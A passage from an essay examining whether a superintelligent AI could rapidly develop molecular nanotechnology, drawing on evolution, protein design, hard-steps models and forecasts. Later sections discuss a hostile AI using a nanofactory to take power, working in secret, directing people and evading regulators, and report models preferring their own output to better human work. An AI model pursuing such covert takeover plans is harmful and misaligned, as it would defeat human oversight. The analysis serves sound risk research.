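and for small *s* the solution is π ≈ 2*s*.

For an advantage of 3 per cent, which is large for a mutation, and a population of 100,000, the two formulas give 768 generations and a 6 per cent chance. If Anyone Builds It reports both figures correctly, but then gives 2,763 generations for the same mutation in a population of a million, where the formula gives about 921. The larger figure fits an advantage of 1 per cent, which Yudkowsky used in the 2007 essay, so the companion seems to have kept the essay's figure without adjusting it for the change in *s*.

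In this example, the slip makes evolution look three times slower than it is, but the choice of organism matters more. 921 human generations of 25 years each take 23,000 years, while bacteria that divide every 20 minutes could go through the same number in 13 days.

A helpful mutation can take longer to arise than to spread. Yudkowsky assumes that copying errors hit any given DNA letter once in 10⁸ copies, so in a population of a million the right mutation appears about once every hundred generations. Each time it appears, it has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, so a successful one takes about 1,700 generations to arrive.

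However, several mutations can spread at once. For African fruit flies, Stephan assumes a typical advantage of 0.2 per cent and a population of five million, so one mutation takes about 20,000 generations to spread. During that time, strongly favoured mutations could arise at about 20 other places on the same chromosome, and sexual reproduction can bring some of them together in the same fly.

Bacteria mostly reproduce without sex, so good mutations in different cells compete, and the winner's descendants displace the rest. According to *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018), the speed of adaptation in very large populations therefore grows only with the logarithm of their size. Because a trillion extra bacteria add little to the search, this is another reason not to use the figure of 10⁴⁰ organisms as a measure of how hard the search was.

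### Changes that help only together

Natural selection has much more trouble with changes that are useful only in combination. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of five genes, each carried by 10 per cent of a population. If the genes are inherited independently, only one organism in 100,000 has all five. Even if the combination is a huge advantage, selection can hardly act on it, because the organism's children will seldom inherit the whole set.

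The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its larynx runs down the neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, a distance of about fifteen feet. The route was direct in fish, and the detour grew as the neck lengthened. Rerouting the nerve would take several changes at once, none of them helpful without the others. An engineer could quickly draw a shorter route, though installing it in a giraffe would be harder.

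The number of simultaneous changes evolution can find depends on the size of the population. In a bacterium, the chance that a given DNA letter changes into another given letter is about 10⁻¹⁰ per division, so the chance of three such changes at once is about 10⁻³⁰. The world's bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) produce about 10³⁰ new cells a year. If all of them carried the right gene, the triple change would occur about once a year. In a population of a million animals, at Yudkowsky's rate of one error in 10⁸, it would take about 10¹⁸ generations.

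Yudkowsky suggested that diamond-making enzymes might need three lucky changes at once, and bhauth replied in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* that three mutations are not especially difficult compared with other things that have evolved. For a gene that is common among microbes, bhauth is right. The mutations may not have to occur at once, since a harmless one can persist until another makes it useful. In Richard Lenski's long-running *E. coli* experiment, one of twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after about 31,000 generations, and earlier mutations had made this possible. The other eleven had not done so by then, so luck also mattered.

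### Wheels

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a design that selection can hardly produce is the freely rotating wheel, because a wheel and its bearing are each useless without the other. If Anyone Builds It counts only three cases in the history of life: ATP synthase, the bacterial flagellum (a spinning tail used for swimming) and its counterpart in archaea, which seems to have evolved separately.

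Bhauth answers that large and small wheels need different explanations. Blood vessels would twist if they led into an animal's wheel, and rolling beats walking only on smooth ground. Molecules don't have these problems, but a part that swings back and forth is usually smaller than one that rotates, easier to evolve, and good enough. Bhauth says rotation did evolve where it helps, as in enzymes that unwind DNA, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and a motor that moves DNA across membranes. Flagellar motors come in many variants, and some can reverse.

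That list uses "wheel" loosely, since an enzyme that turns as it follows the DNA helix has no axle spinning in a bearing. Bhauth also notes that biologists once thought certain viruses packed their DNA with a rotating motor, but now think the DNA moves around the inside of a channel without either the DNA or the channel rotating. So three may still be about the right number of true wheels.

In 2007 Armen Mulkidjanian, Eugene Koonin and colleagues proposed that ATP synthase descends from an unwinding enzyme, a ring of proteins that pulled RNA through its centre. In their account, the ring joined a membrane channel and pushed RNA, and later proteins, out of the cell. Eventually a protein got stuck in the ring and became the shaft. If they are right, every stage was useful, and the shaft and the ring never had to appear at the same time.

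That would make the wheel a poor example of a design evolution can't reach. It would still be an example of one evolution reaches slowly, since the route went through several machines with other purposes. David Baker's group, by contrast, designed protein axles and rings directly, though without a way to power them. Evolution's route to the wheel also suggests some caution about the atom-handling arm that Yudkowsky and Soares think selection could never build, since half an arm may be useful as something else even if it doesn't work as an arm.

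### How rare are working proteins?

Experiments can test how hard the search is at the level of single proteins. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with a random stretch of 80 amino acids, and passed them over ATP fixed to a solid support. They washed away everything that did not stick, copied what remained and repeated the process. Four families of ATP-binding proteins emerged, unrelated to each other or to any known natural protein. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ binds ATP, which means a couple of billionths of a gram of random protein would contain one that does.

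In 2004 Douglas Axe reached a very different estimate, about one working sequence in 10⁷⁷. He started with a weakened version of an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin, scrambled a section of it ten amino acids at a time, and measured how often the enzyme still worked. He then extrapolated to the whole section, which is 150 amino acids long. A sample of 10⁷⁷ molecules of that length would weigh more than all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

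The two experiments tested different functions, and binding ATP is much easier than breaking open a penicillin molecule. Axe also extrapolated from a few small regions of one enzyme, and critics object that he started with a weakened enzyme, which tolerates fewer further changes than a healthy one. The true rarity of enzymes is probably between the two figures, but nobody knows where.

Axe's figure gives the odds of success for someone who picks sequences at random, so even that figure would not show that evolution's task was hopeless, or that a designer's is. Once the first proteins existed, natural selection started from ones that already worked, and its success depended on whether small changes led from one useful protein to another.

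Laboratories have tested this by *directed evolution*, in which researchers mutate a gene, measure a few hundred or a few thousand of the resulting proteins, keep the best and repeat. In 1993 Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold used it to make an enzyme 256 times as active as the original in a solvent that normally weakens it severely. In 2016 Arnold's group used three mutations to make a protein from a hot-spring bacterium join carbon to silicon at least 15 times as efficiently as the best chemical catalysts.

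No known organism makes carbon–silicon bonds, but researchers produced an enzyme that does by making three mutations to a natural protein. Evolution had gone four billion years without such an enzyme because nothing in nature had selected for one, not because it was difficult to reach. This is strong evidence for the quick-designer view, at least for changes close to what already exists. The researchers still had to start from a natural protein, and they found the mutations by testing rather than by reasoning.

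### Five hundred million years in a few weeks?

EvolutionaryScale's protein language model, ESM3, seems to show how much faster a designer can go over longer distances. Its developers trained it on more than two billion natural proteins. They gave it the few amino acids that make green fluorescent protein glow, along with part of the structure around them, and asked it for the rest.

The developers first made and tested 88 designs. Several glowed, some about as brightly as natural proteins. They picked one about fifty times dimmer because it was unusually different from any known fluorescent protein. They had the model continue from that design, and another round of tests found a protein about as bright as natural ones. It differs from the closest known fluorescent protein at 96 of its 229 positions. Natural fluorescent proteins that different belong to animals whose lineages separated more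 than 500 million years ago, so the developers titled their paper *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*.

The comparison measures the distance between two sequences, not how long evolution would need to find a new fluorescent protein. The animals' common ancestor already glowed, so the 500 million years weren't a search for one. Over that time, selection kept the protein working while harmless changes accumulated in both lineages. Similarly, two people who wander out of the same town for a year may end up a hundred miles apart, though traveling that distance directly would take far less time.

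ESM3's result is still impressive. In a 2016 study of a natural fluorescent protein, half of the variants with four random mutations no longer glowed. If every further four mutations also halved the survivors, only about one variant in 17 million would survive 96 of them, and in practice damage accumulates faster. ESM3 needed fewer than a hundred attempts to find the dim but distant protein. However, it had learned from billions of evolution's successes, and no such collection exists for machines unlike anything in nature.

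### The search had to succeed here

A further problem with reasoning from evolution's success is that nobody would exist to ask about it on a planet where evolution had failed to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom examine this problem for the argument that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. The roboticist Hans Moravec made that argument in 1976 and compared it with the example of birds.

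Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that looks back will find that evolution produced its ancestors. The same goes for anything else that people needed in order to exist, such as the first cells and their ribosomes.

This weakens the inference that a task can't have been very hard if a blind process did it. The existence proof still holds, because a ribosome that arose by extreme luck shows what is possible just as well as any other.

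How much evolution's history can tell us about the difficulty of producing intelligence depends on a dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as though you were a random member of whichever group exists. Heads then becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, since everyone would be in those rooms after heads and only 1 per cent after tails. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence also favours tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, and the odds return to even.

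The self-indication assumption makes universes where intelligence evolves easily far more probable because they contain more observers, and the problem nearly disappears. But this increase in probability is so large that it would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, and Shulman and Bostrom concede that some people will find that objectionable.

Under self-sampling alone, the useful evidence comes from things that evolved without being necessary for human existence, such as octopuses and crows. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. So evolving a fairly clever animal from one with simple nerves is probably not very hard. Evolving neurons in the first place may have been hard, since all these animals inherited them from a common ancestor.

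The same test works for molecular machines. People would find ATP synthase in their cells no matter how lucky its origin was, because their ancestors depended on it. It is much less obvious that human existence required separate swimming motors in bacteria and archaea, so those motors are better evidence that evolution can produce rotary motors without unusual luck.

### Hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than the lifetime of the Sun, and that Earth was lucky. He saw no reason why the two times should be close. If intelligence typically evolved in much less than the Sun's lifetime, people would probably have appeared when the Earth was young, but they appeared late.

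On this view evolution had to pass one or more *hard steps*, each unlikely to happen in the time available. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) explains the idea with dice. Two sixes in a row are very likely in hundreds of throws, but the chance of getting them in a dozen is only about 24 per cent.

When several hard steps must all be completed before a deadline, the successful cases spend about the same time on each, however hard it is. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the two easy locks take about as long as expected, but the three hard ones each take roughly a quarter of an hour. Even if the last lock took a million years on average, the successful pickers would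 still have opened it in about a quarter of an hour, because the sample excludes anyone who ran out of time.

The time a hard step took on Earth is almost no evidence of how hard it was. Even the early appearance of life is only weak evidence that life starts easily. If there were four hard steps in a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, the first would fall within the opening 500 million years on about 32 per cent of the planets that completed all four in that period.

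Timing limits the number of hard steps. The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*, so the more there are, the closer the last one tends to come to the end of a planet's habitable period. The Earth probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which means that people appeared four-fifths of the way through. With seven hard steps, 21 per cent (0.8⁷) of the planets that completed them all in time would finish that early, and with twenty, only about 1 per cent would. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolution cannot have required hundreds of successive hard steps, and that at most one is likely in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

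Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They consider the usual five candidates, which are life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they suggest explanations for this other than improbability.

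Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent compartment for photosynthesis. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if such a small group had lived and died out early in Earth's history, nobody would have learned of it. The first lineage to succeed may also block others by taking the food and space or by changing the planet. For instance, once photosynthesis had added oxygen to the air, new life could probably no longer start as it had before.

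They also attribute the late arrival of humans to oxygen. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level to live permanently anywhere, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Nothing like a human could have evolved much earlier, however easy the biology was.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen might have been a lucky step. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* points out that the model also explains why nobody has seen signs of intelligent life elsewhere. Hanson's reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, argues that three to nine hard steps fit the Earth's history reasonably well.

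Neither account lets us infer how difficult a design is from the four billion years evolution took. If Carter is right, the delays are about the same length however hard the steps were. If Mills and colleagues are right, much of that time was spent waiting for the air to change, which an engineer doesn't have to do.

### Evolution as computation

Another way to measure the search is by the computing needed to repeat it, which Shulman and Bostrom estimated for intelligence. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10²⁵, about a tenth of them in insects. They estimated that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. However, the inputs they list seem to give at least 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 ran at 10¹⁶ operations a second.

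Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in 2020 as part of a forecast of advanced AI. Cotra multiplied the rate of computation in all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment by the time since neurons appeared, and got about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra meant this as a rough upper bound, since engineers who know what they want should not need more computation than a blind process used.

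If Earth was not unusually lucky, the estimate of evolution's computation is an upper bound on the computation needed to find intelligence. But if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, a reliable search would need about a billion times as much. The estimate also omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

For intelligence, the bound now looks very loose. Language models can do much of the intellectual work that people do, and the largest training runs of 2025 used fewer than 10²⁷ operations, less than a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's figure. Some of that reduction came from training the models on human writing, which evolution did not have. But Shulman and Bostrom had thought that better methods might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and a reduction of 14 is within that range.

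A similar saving may not be available for molecular machines. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution had a physically realistic world "for free". Every mutant protein interacted with real water, heat and neighbouring molecules, and its cell lived or died accordingly. An engineer has to calculate those effects or measure them in a laboratory.

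## What a superintelligent first mover would still have to find out

A superintelligence could use many measurements that people have already made. Human laboratories have studied proteins, surfaces and reactions for more than a century and have published much of what they found. The Wright brothers, who were the first to fly a powered airplane, similarly built on Otto Lilienthal's earlier work with gliders.

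An AI that set out today to build a molecular factory could read Drexler's designs, Freitas and Merkle's simulated reactions and CBN's papers on placing carbon. It could use existing microscopes and order DNA from existing suppliers. It could also learn from failures. Moriarty's account of ten months of work on diamond, for example, shows that the next inventor should find a quick way of repairing tips before doing anything else.

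But laboratories seldom describe their failures so fully, and some know-how is never written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None got one working from published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had already built one. An AI that had read everything published would have the same difficulty until it asked those people or worked out what they had left out.

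Rivals can read the same papers, so this inheritance shortens the work without giving the AI a lead.

### Nature as design data

Genomes and protein structures prove that certain machines are possible and supply millions of worked examples. Much of what designers know about proteins comes from comparing versions of the same protein in different species.

Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, with room between them for only one large side chain. Among 1,000 versions of the protein, each position has a large side chain half the time. If the two positions varied independently, about 250 versions would have large side chains at both. Almost none do, because organisms with such a badly fitting protein left fewer offspring. The missing combination shows that the two amino acids are neighbours, even if they are far apart along the chain. AlphaFold 2 combines patterns like this with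 what it learned from measured structures.

Protein language models such as ESM3 learn from sequences in a different way. During training, a program hides some of the amino acids in a natural protein, and the model assigns a probability to each of the twenty possibilities at each hidden position. The program then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the correct amino acid. Uniform guessing would give each possibility 5 per cent. To do much better, the model has to learn regularities, such as the tendency of oily amino acids to sit in the protein's interior.

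In 2023 David Baker's group published a design program, RFdiffusion, which works as follows:

1. Researchers take known protein structures and shift their parts at random, a little at a time, until nothing recognisable remains.
2. They train a network to undo each small shift.
3. The trained network starts from random positions and "undoes" shifts that never happened, which produces the backbone of a new protein.
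4. A second network chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone, and AlphaFold 2 checks whether they would.
5. A laboratory makes the best candidates and tests them.

The group used it to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. They found working proteins among fewer than a hundred designs per target, where older methods had needed thousands. So a superintelligence would begin the first stage of Drexler's route with good tools, and it could probably improve them.

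### Where nature's examples run out

These models are most reliable for proteins that resemble their training examples, which are mostly stable proteins built from the standard twenty amino acids. Designed enzymes work because a new protein can do something no natural one does and still rely on familiar chemistry. But no organism has an enzyme that builds diamond, so there are no sequences of such enzymes to compare, and a diamondoid gear has no sequence at all.

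Measurements are scarce too. The main trials in CBN's two 2026 papers total 557 attempts, with two versions of one tool. By comparison, AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds roughly a quarter of a million structures.

A designer could try to make up the difference by calculation, since quantum mechanics applies to carbon in a machine as well as in a cell, but accurate calculations quickly become slow as molecules get larger. With the method chemists usually treat as their standard of accuracy, computing time grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so a molecule ten times as large takes ten million times as long. With density functional theory, the usual faster method, computing time grows with about the third power, so the same increase in size makes the calculation take 1,000 times as long. But density functional theory approximates how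 electrons influence one another, and its error can be larger than the energy difference that decides a reaction. In CBN's tool, that difference was very small.

Chemists already train models on accurate calculations for small groups of atoms and apply them to larger ones. A superintelligence might do this far better. The amount of computation today's methods need doesn't rule out a shortcut like AlphaFold 2, but to check such a shortcut for diamondoid machines, somebody would first have to make most of the measurements.

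### Four inputs

The remaining work needs ideas, computation, experiments and toolmaking, in very different amounts at the beginning and end of Drexler's route.

| Input | Protein machine in water | Diamondoid machine in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A function and a shape that would perform it | A set of reactions that can make every part, including the tools |
| Computation | Models trained on natural proteins | Quantum calculations, with few measurements to check them |
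| Experiments | Days or weeks, with thousands of variants side by side | One tip and one surface at a time, often near 4 kelvin |
| Tools | Mostly on sale | Mostly not yet built |

If the four kinds of work follow one another, the total time is

*T* = *t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + *t*₃/*s*₃ + *t*₄/*s*₄,

where each *t* is the time that kind of work would take at the human pace and each *s* is how many times faster the AI does it. The physicist titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, guessed that a diamondoid nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone ever built one. Suppose that nine-tenths of those 60 years would go on thinking, and that an AI thinks 10,000 times as fast as people, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use. The 54 years of thinking shrink to two days, but the other six years remain. If thinking takes up only a third of the time, 40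 years remain.

So even if premise 5 is right and the work is mostly thinking, premise 6 doesn't follow unless the AI also speeds up the physical work or avoids it. But the formula treats the amount of physical work as fixed, and a better thinker might need fewer experiments.

### Kokotajlo and titotal

Titotal's post reviewed the research on diamond and concluded that Drexler-style machinery would be a poor plan for an enemy of humanity. A commenter replied that the post missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could do the work in a few years. The commenter was Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, who posted as kokotajlod, a profile that links to Kokotajlo's account on LessWrong. The two exchanged estimates:

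| Claim | Kokotajlo | Titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Some self-copying machine, of any material, could surpass living things | 95% | Above 95% |
| A powerful nanofactory of some kind will appear | About 50% | No figure, but not within a few years |
| It will be diamondoid | About 5% | No figure |

In the second row, Kokotajlo and titotal meant different things. Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more impressive and programmable than ordinary life, while titotal meant only something more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and had no idea how much more impressive it could be. Apart from that difference, they nearly agree about *p*, the chance that such a machine is possible if it can be made of any material.

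They disagree about *q*, the chance of success if it is possible. Kokotajlo's value for *q* is about 53 per cent (50 divided by 95), but only 6 per cent for diamondoid (5 divided by 80). Kokotajlo's explanation was that the best material in theory probably takes far more work than one that is merely good enough. Titotal doubted diamondoid because the process has many steps, any of which would stop it if unworkable, and because simulations had already shown problems such as tools sticking to each other.

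Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that if a designer uses a material less stiff than diamondoid, parts drift into place, steps sometimes fail, and the factory needs a system of repair and recycling, as a cell does. Such a machine might be easier to build but less likely to be a decisive technology.

Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to come up with ideas easily, but was unsure whether computation or experimental data would be the main constraint. Titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck if the AI had to work in secret. It would have to hire people, who work at a human pace, or build an automated laboratory, which would also take people and probably more than a few years.

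Kokotajlo answered that the AIs would direct people's hands without slowing to a human pace of thought, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or at most a few years. But this assumed an "obedient human nation of servants", and Kokotajlo agreed that working in secret would be harder. Titotal asked why nobody in such a nation would warn the rest of the world, and why an AI that could control people's minds would need nanotechnology at all. The second question is a fair one for anyone who offers the factory as the means of taking power, since an AI with a whole country at its disposal already has a good deal of power.

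Both admitted that they were guessing. Kokotajlo recommended spreading uncertainty over many orders of magnitude, since nobody knows how much work is left. Suppose the factory needs at least as much experimental work as people have already done and at most ten billion times as much, with equal odds for each factor of ten. An AI that could do 100 times as much would have a 20 per cent chance of success, and one that could do 100,000 times as much would have a 50 per cent chance. If the C$220 million project at CBN is the baseline for costs, 100 times as much work would cost C$22 billion, which a rich country could afford. Doing 100,000 times as much would cost C$22 trillion, about seven times what Canada produces in a year. On these assumptions, an AI would have to make experiments much cheaper before its chances approached Kokotajlo's 50 per cent.

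*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, proposes a way to replace such guesses. Epoch AI thinks people have worked hard on how capable AIs might become and hardly at all on how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It suggests defining one technology precisely, fixing assumptions about the number, speed and equipment of the AIs, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. Epoch AI could name only one public example of such work, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could build and that could double in size within weeks.

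The method doesn't require anyone to imagine a superintelligence. If a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, could build a nanofactory in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, that would be less conclusive, because smarter ones might still succeed.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that careful thought can often reduce the number of experiments needed. *If Anyone Builds It* compares software with space probes. Software engineers test constantly because tests take little time or effort. A probe's designers get one launch, so they think much harder beforehand and pack it with instruments that they can operate from Earth. A mind that could think easily but had to wait on slow experiments would plan every experiment as carefully as a probe launch and design it to yield as much information as possible.

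Working that way is sensible and would surely save time. But roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed at least in part, even though engineers build probes from parts they have tested thoroughly on the ground, and the first molecular factory would have few tested parts.

Their other example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers first tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, by measuring how much the Sun bends starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful physicists could already tell the theory was right because it explained a long-standing discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They put the wait for the eclipse test at eight years, apparently counting from 1911, when Einstein published a first figure for the bending that was half the correct one. He corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had measured the effect, so the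 history supports their case even better than they say. It also shows the danger of acting too early, since a device built on the 1911 figure would have been off by a factor of two.

But gravity is unusually well suited to this kind of reasoning, because one theory with one measured constant covers every planet. CBN's tool, by contrast, behaved quite differently on two versions of the same silicon surface.

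*If Anyone Builds It* adds that an inventor who can't decide between two theories can prepare for both. For example, engineers gave the GPS satellites one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This works well for a single question with two answers, but covering every combination of answers to twenty such questions would take about a million designs, unless the questions can be settled separately.

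Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, had criticised this line of thought years before. His essay *Thinkism*, from The Technium, is named after his word for the belief that being smart enough is all it takes to solve a problem. The essay criticises a scenario very like the one in *AGI Ruin*, except that the AI solves protein folding in a few hours and has its first proteins two days later.

Kelly objects that thinking about possible data does not produce the data. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything published, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

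The last claim is too strong, as Einstein's correction of 1915 shows, and AlphaFold 2 has made the first step of the scenario look much less absurd than when Kelly wrote. Kelly's main point still holds, but it mostly counts against a superintelligence that needs no experiments at all. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a very fast civilisation must sometimes wait for results.

Kelly's examples are also slower than this purpose requires. Researchers studying human ageing have to wait for people to age, but a molecular machine completes its cycle in a tiny fraction of a second. Most of the delay in studying one therefore comes from preparing the sample and the instrument, which engineers can shorten.

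### Ideas that a computer can check

The best evidence in 2026 that AI can produce new ideas easily comes from mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November, 167 years after the hypothesis was posed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

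This evidence bears on ideas, and to some extent on computation, since developers can run many copies of a model at once. One argument against premise 5 relied on the decades mathematicians have spent looking for explicit versions of Erdős's parties. The evidence weakens that argument because, after 2026, the time people need is a poor guide to the time an AI would need.

A computer can check every line of a mathematical proof, so an AI can try a great many approaches and learn at once which ones work. An AI designing a molecular factory could check the geometry and stiffness of its parts the same way. It couldn't check as easily whether a tool would release its carbon atoms, so it would learn from its mistakes much more slowly.

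A discovery in biology shows the same division. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The same work would have taken one agent a little over two years. The result bears on ideas and computation, and also on nature as design data, since the system already existed in bacterial DNA. In early October the system's function was still unknown, and finding it out takes experiments.

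The agents' share of the credit for the discovery is disputed. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calls it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them. If people told the agents where to look, the discovery is still evidence that AI can search quickly, but weaker evidence that it can choose what to search for.

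### Choosing what to do next

Current models are worse at that kind of choice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while they continued to improve exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

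Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tried models on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But the leading models had averaged 65 per cent of the marks in an earlier round in October, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November the best model averaged 82 per cent.

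In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first tests they ran, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. The gap is partly due to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so it works best where a program can check them.

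These results bear on research decisions rather than proofs, such as which material to try, which failure deserves another week of work, and when to give up on a surface, as the Nottingham group did with diamond. An AI with poor judgement could waste scarce laboratory time however quickly it thought.

They have little bearing on a superintelligence, which by definition would do research better than the best people, and more on the order in which AI gains its abilities. If AI becomes superhuman at checkable work long before it has good judgement, the first AI to attempt a molecular factory may be excellent at calculation but still rely on people to choose its experiments. The jump in Epoch's scores between October and November suggests that the gap between the two abilities could be short.

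Kapoor and colleagues also expect human institutions to hold back the effects of AI. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. This applies only partly to a hostile first mover, which would not ask a regulator for approval. But it would still have to get its machines to work without attracting attention.

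### Laboratories that run themselves

If progress is limited by how fast experiments can be done, automated laboratories are the most obvious way to speed it up. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, reported connecting GPT-5 to one. The model chose mixtures for making protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the test protein had fallen by about 40 per cent. People still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines.

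This is direct evidence about experiments, and about the part of Drexler's route that starts with ribosomes, since the mixtures contain bacterial ribosomes. It shows that an AI can run thousands of tests in parallel, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But the rounds still had to happen in sequence, because each depended on the results of the last. The case was also favourable because the protein glows and a machine can read the result instantly.

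An automated laboratory for solid materials had more trouble reading its results. In 2023 the A-Lab at Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reanalyzed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They argued that the software had often mistaken a known compound with disordered atoms for a new one with ordered atoms. A factory that depends on the position of every atom would fail if it made the same mistake. The robots had sped up the mixing and heating, but experts still took months to work out what the robots had made.

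Neither laboratory made its own equipment, and evidence about building tools is the scarcest of the four. A superintelligence might design a better microscope in an afternoon, but a person or robot would then have to machine the parts, assemble them and pump the air out of the chamber. Baking the last of the water off the chamber walls alone usually takes a day or two, however fast the designer thinks.
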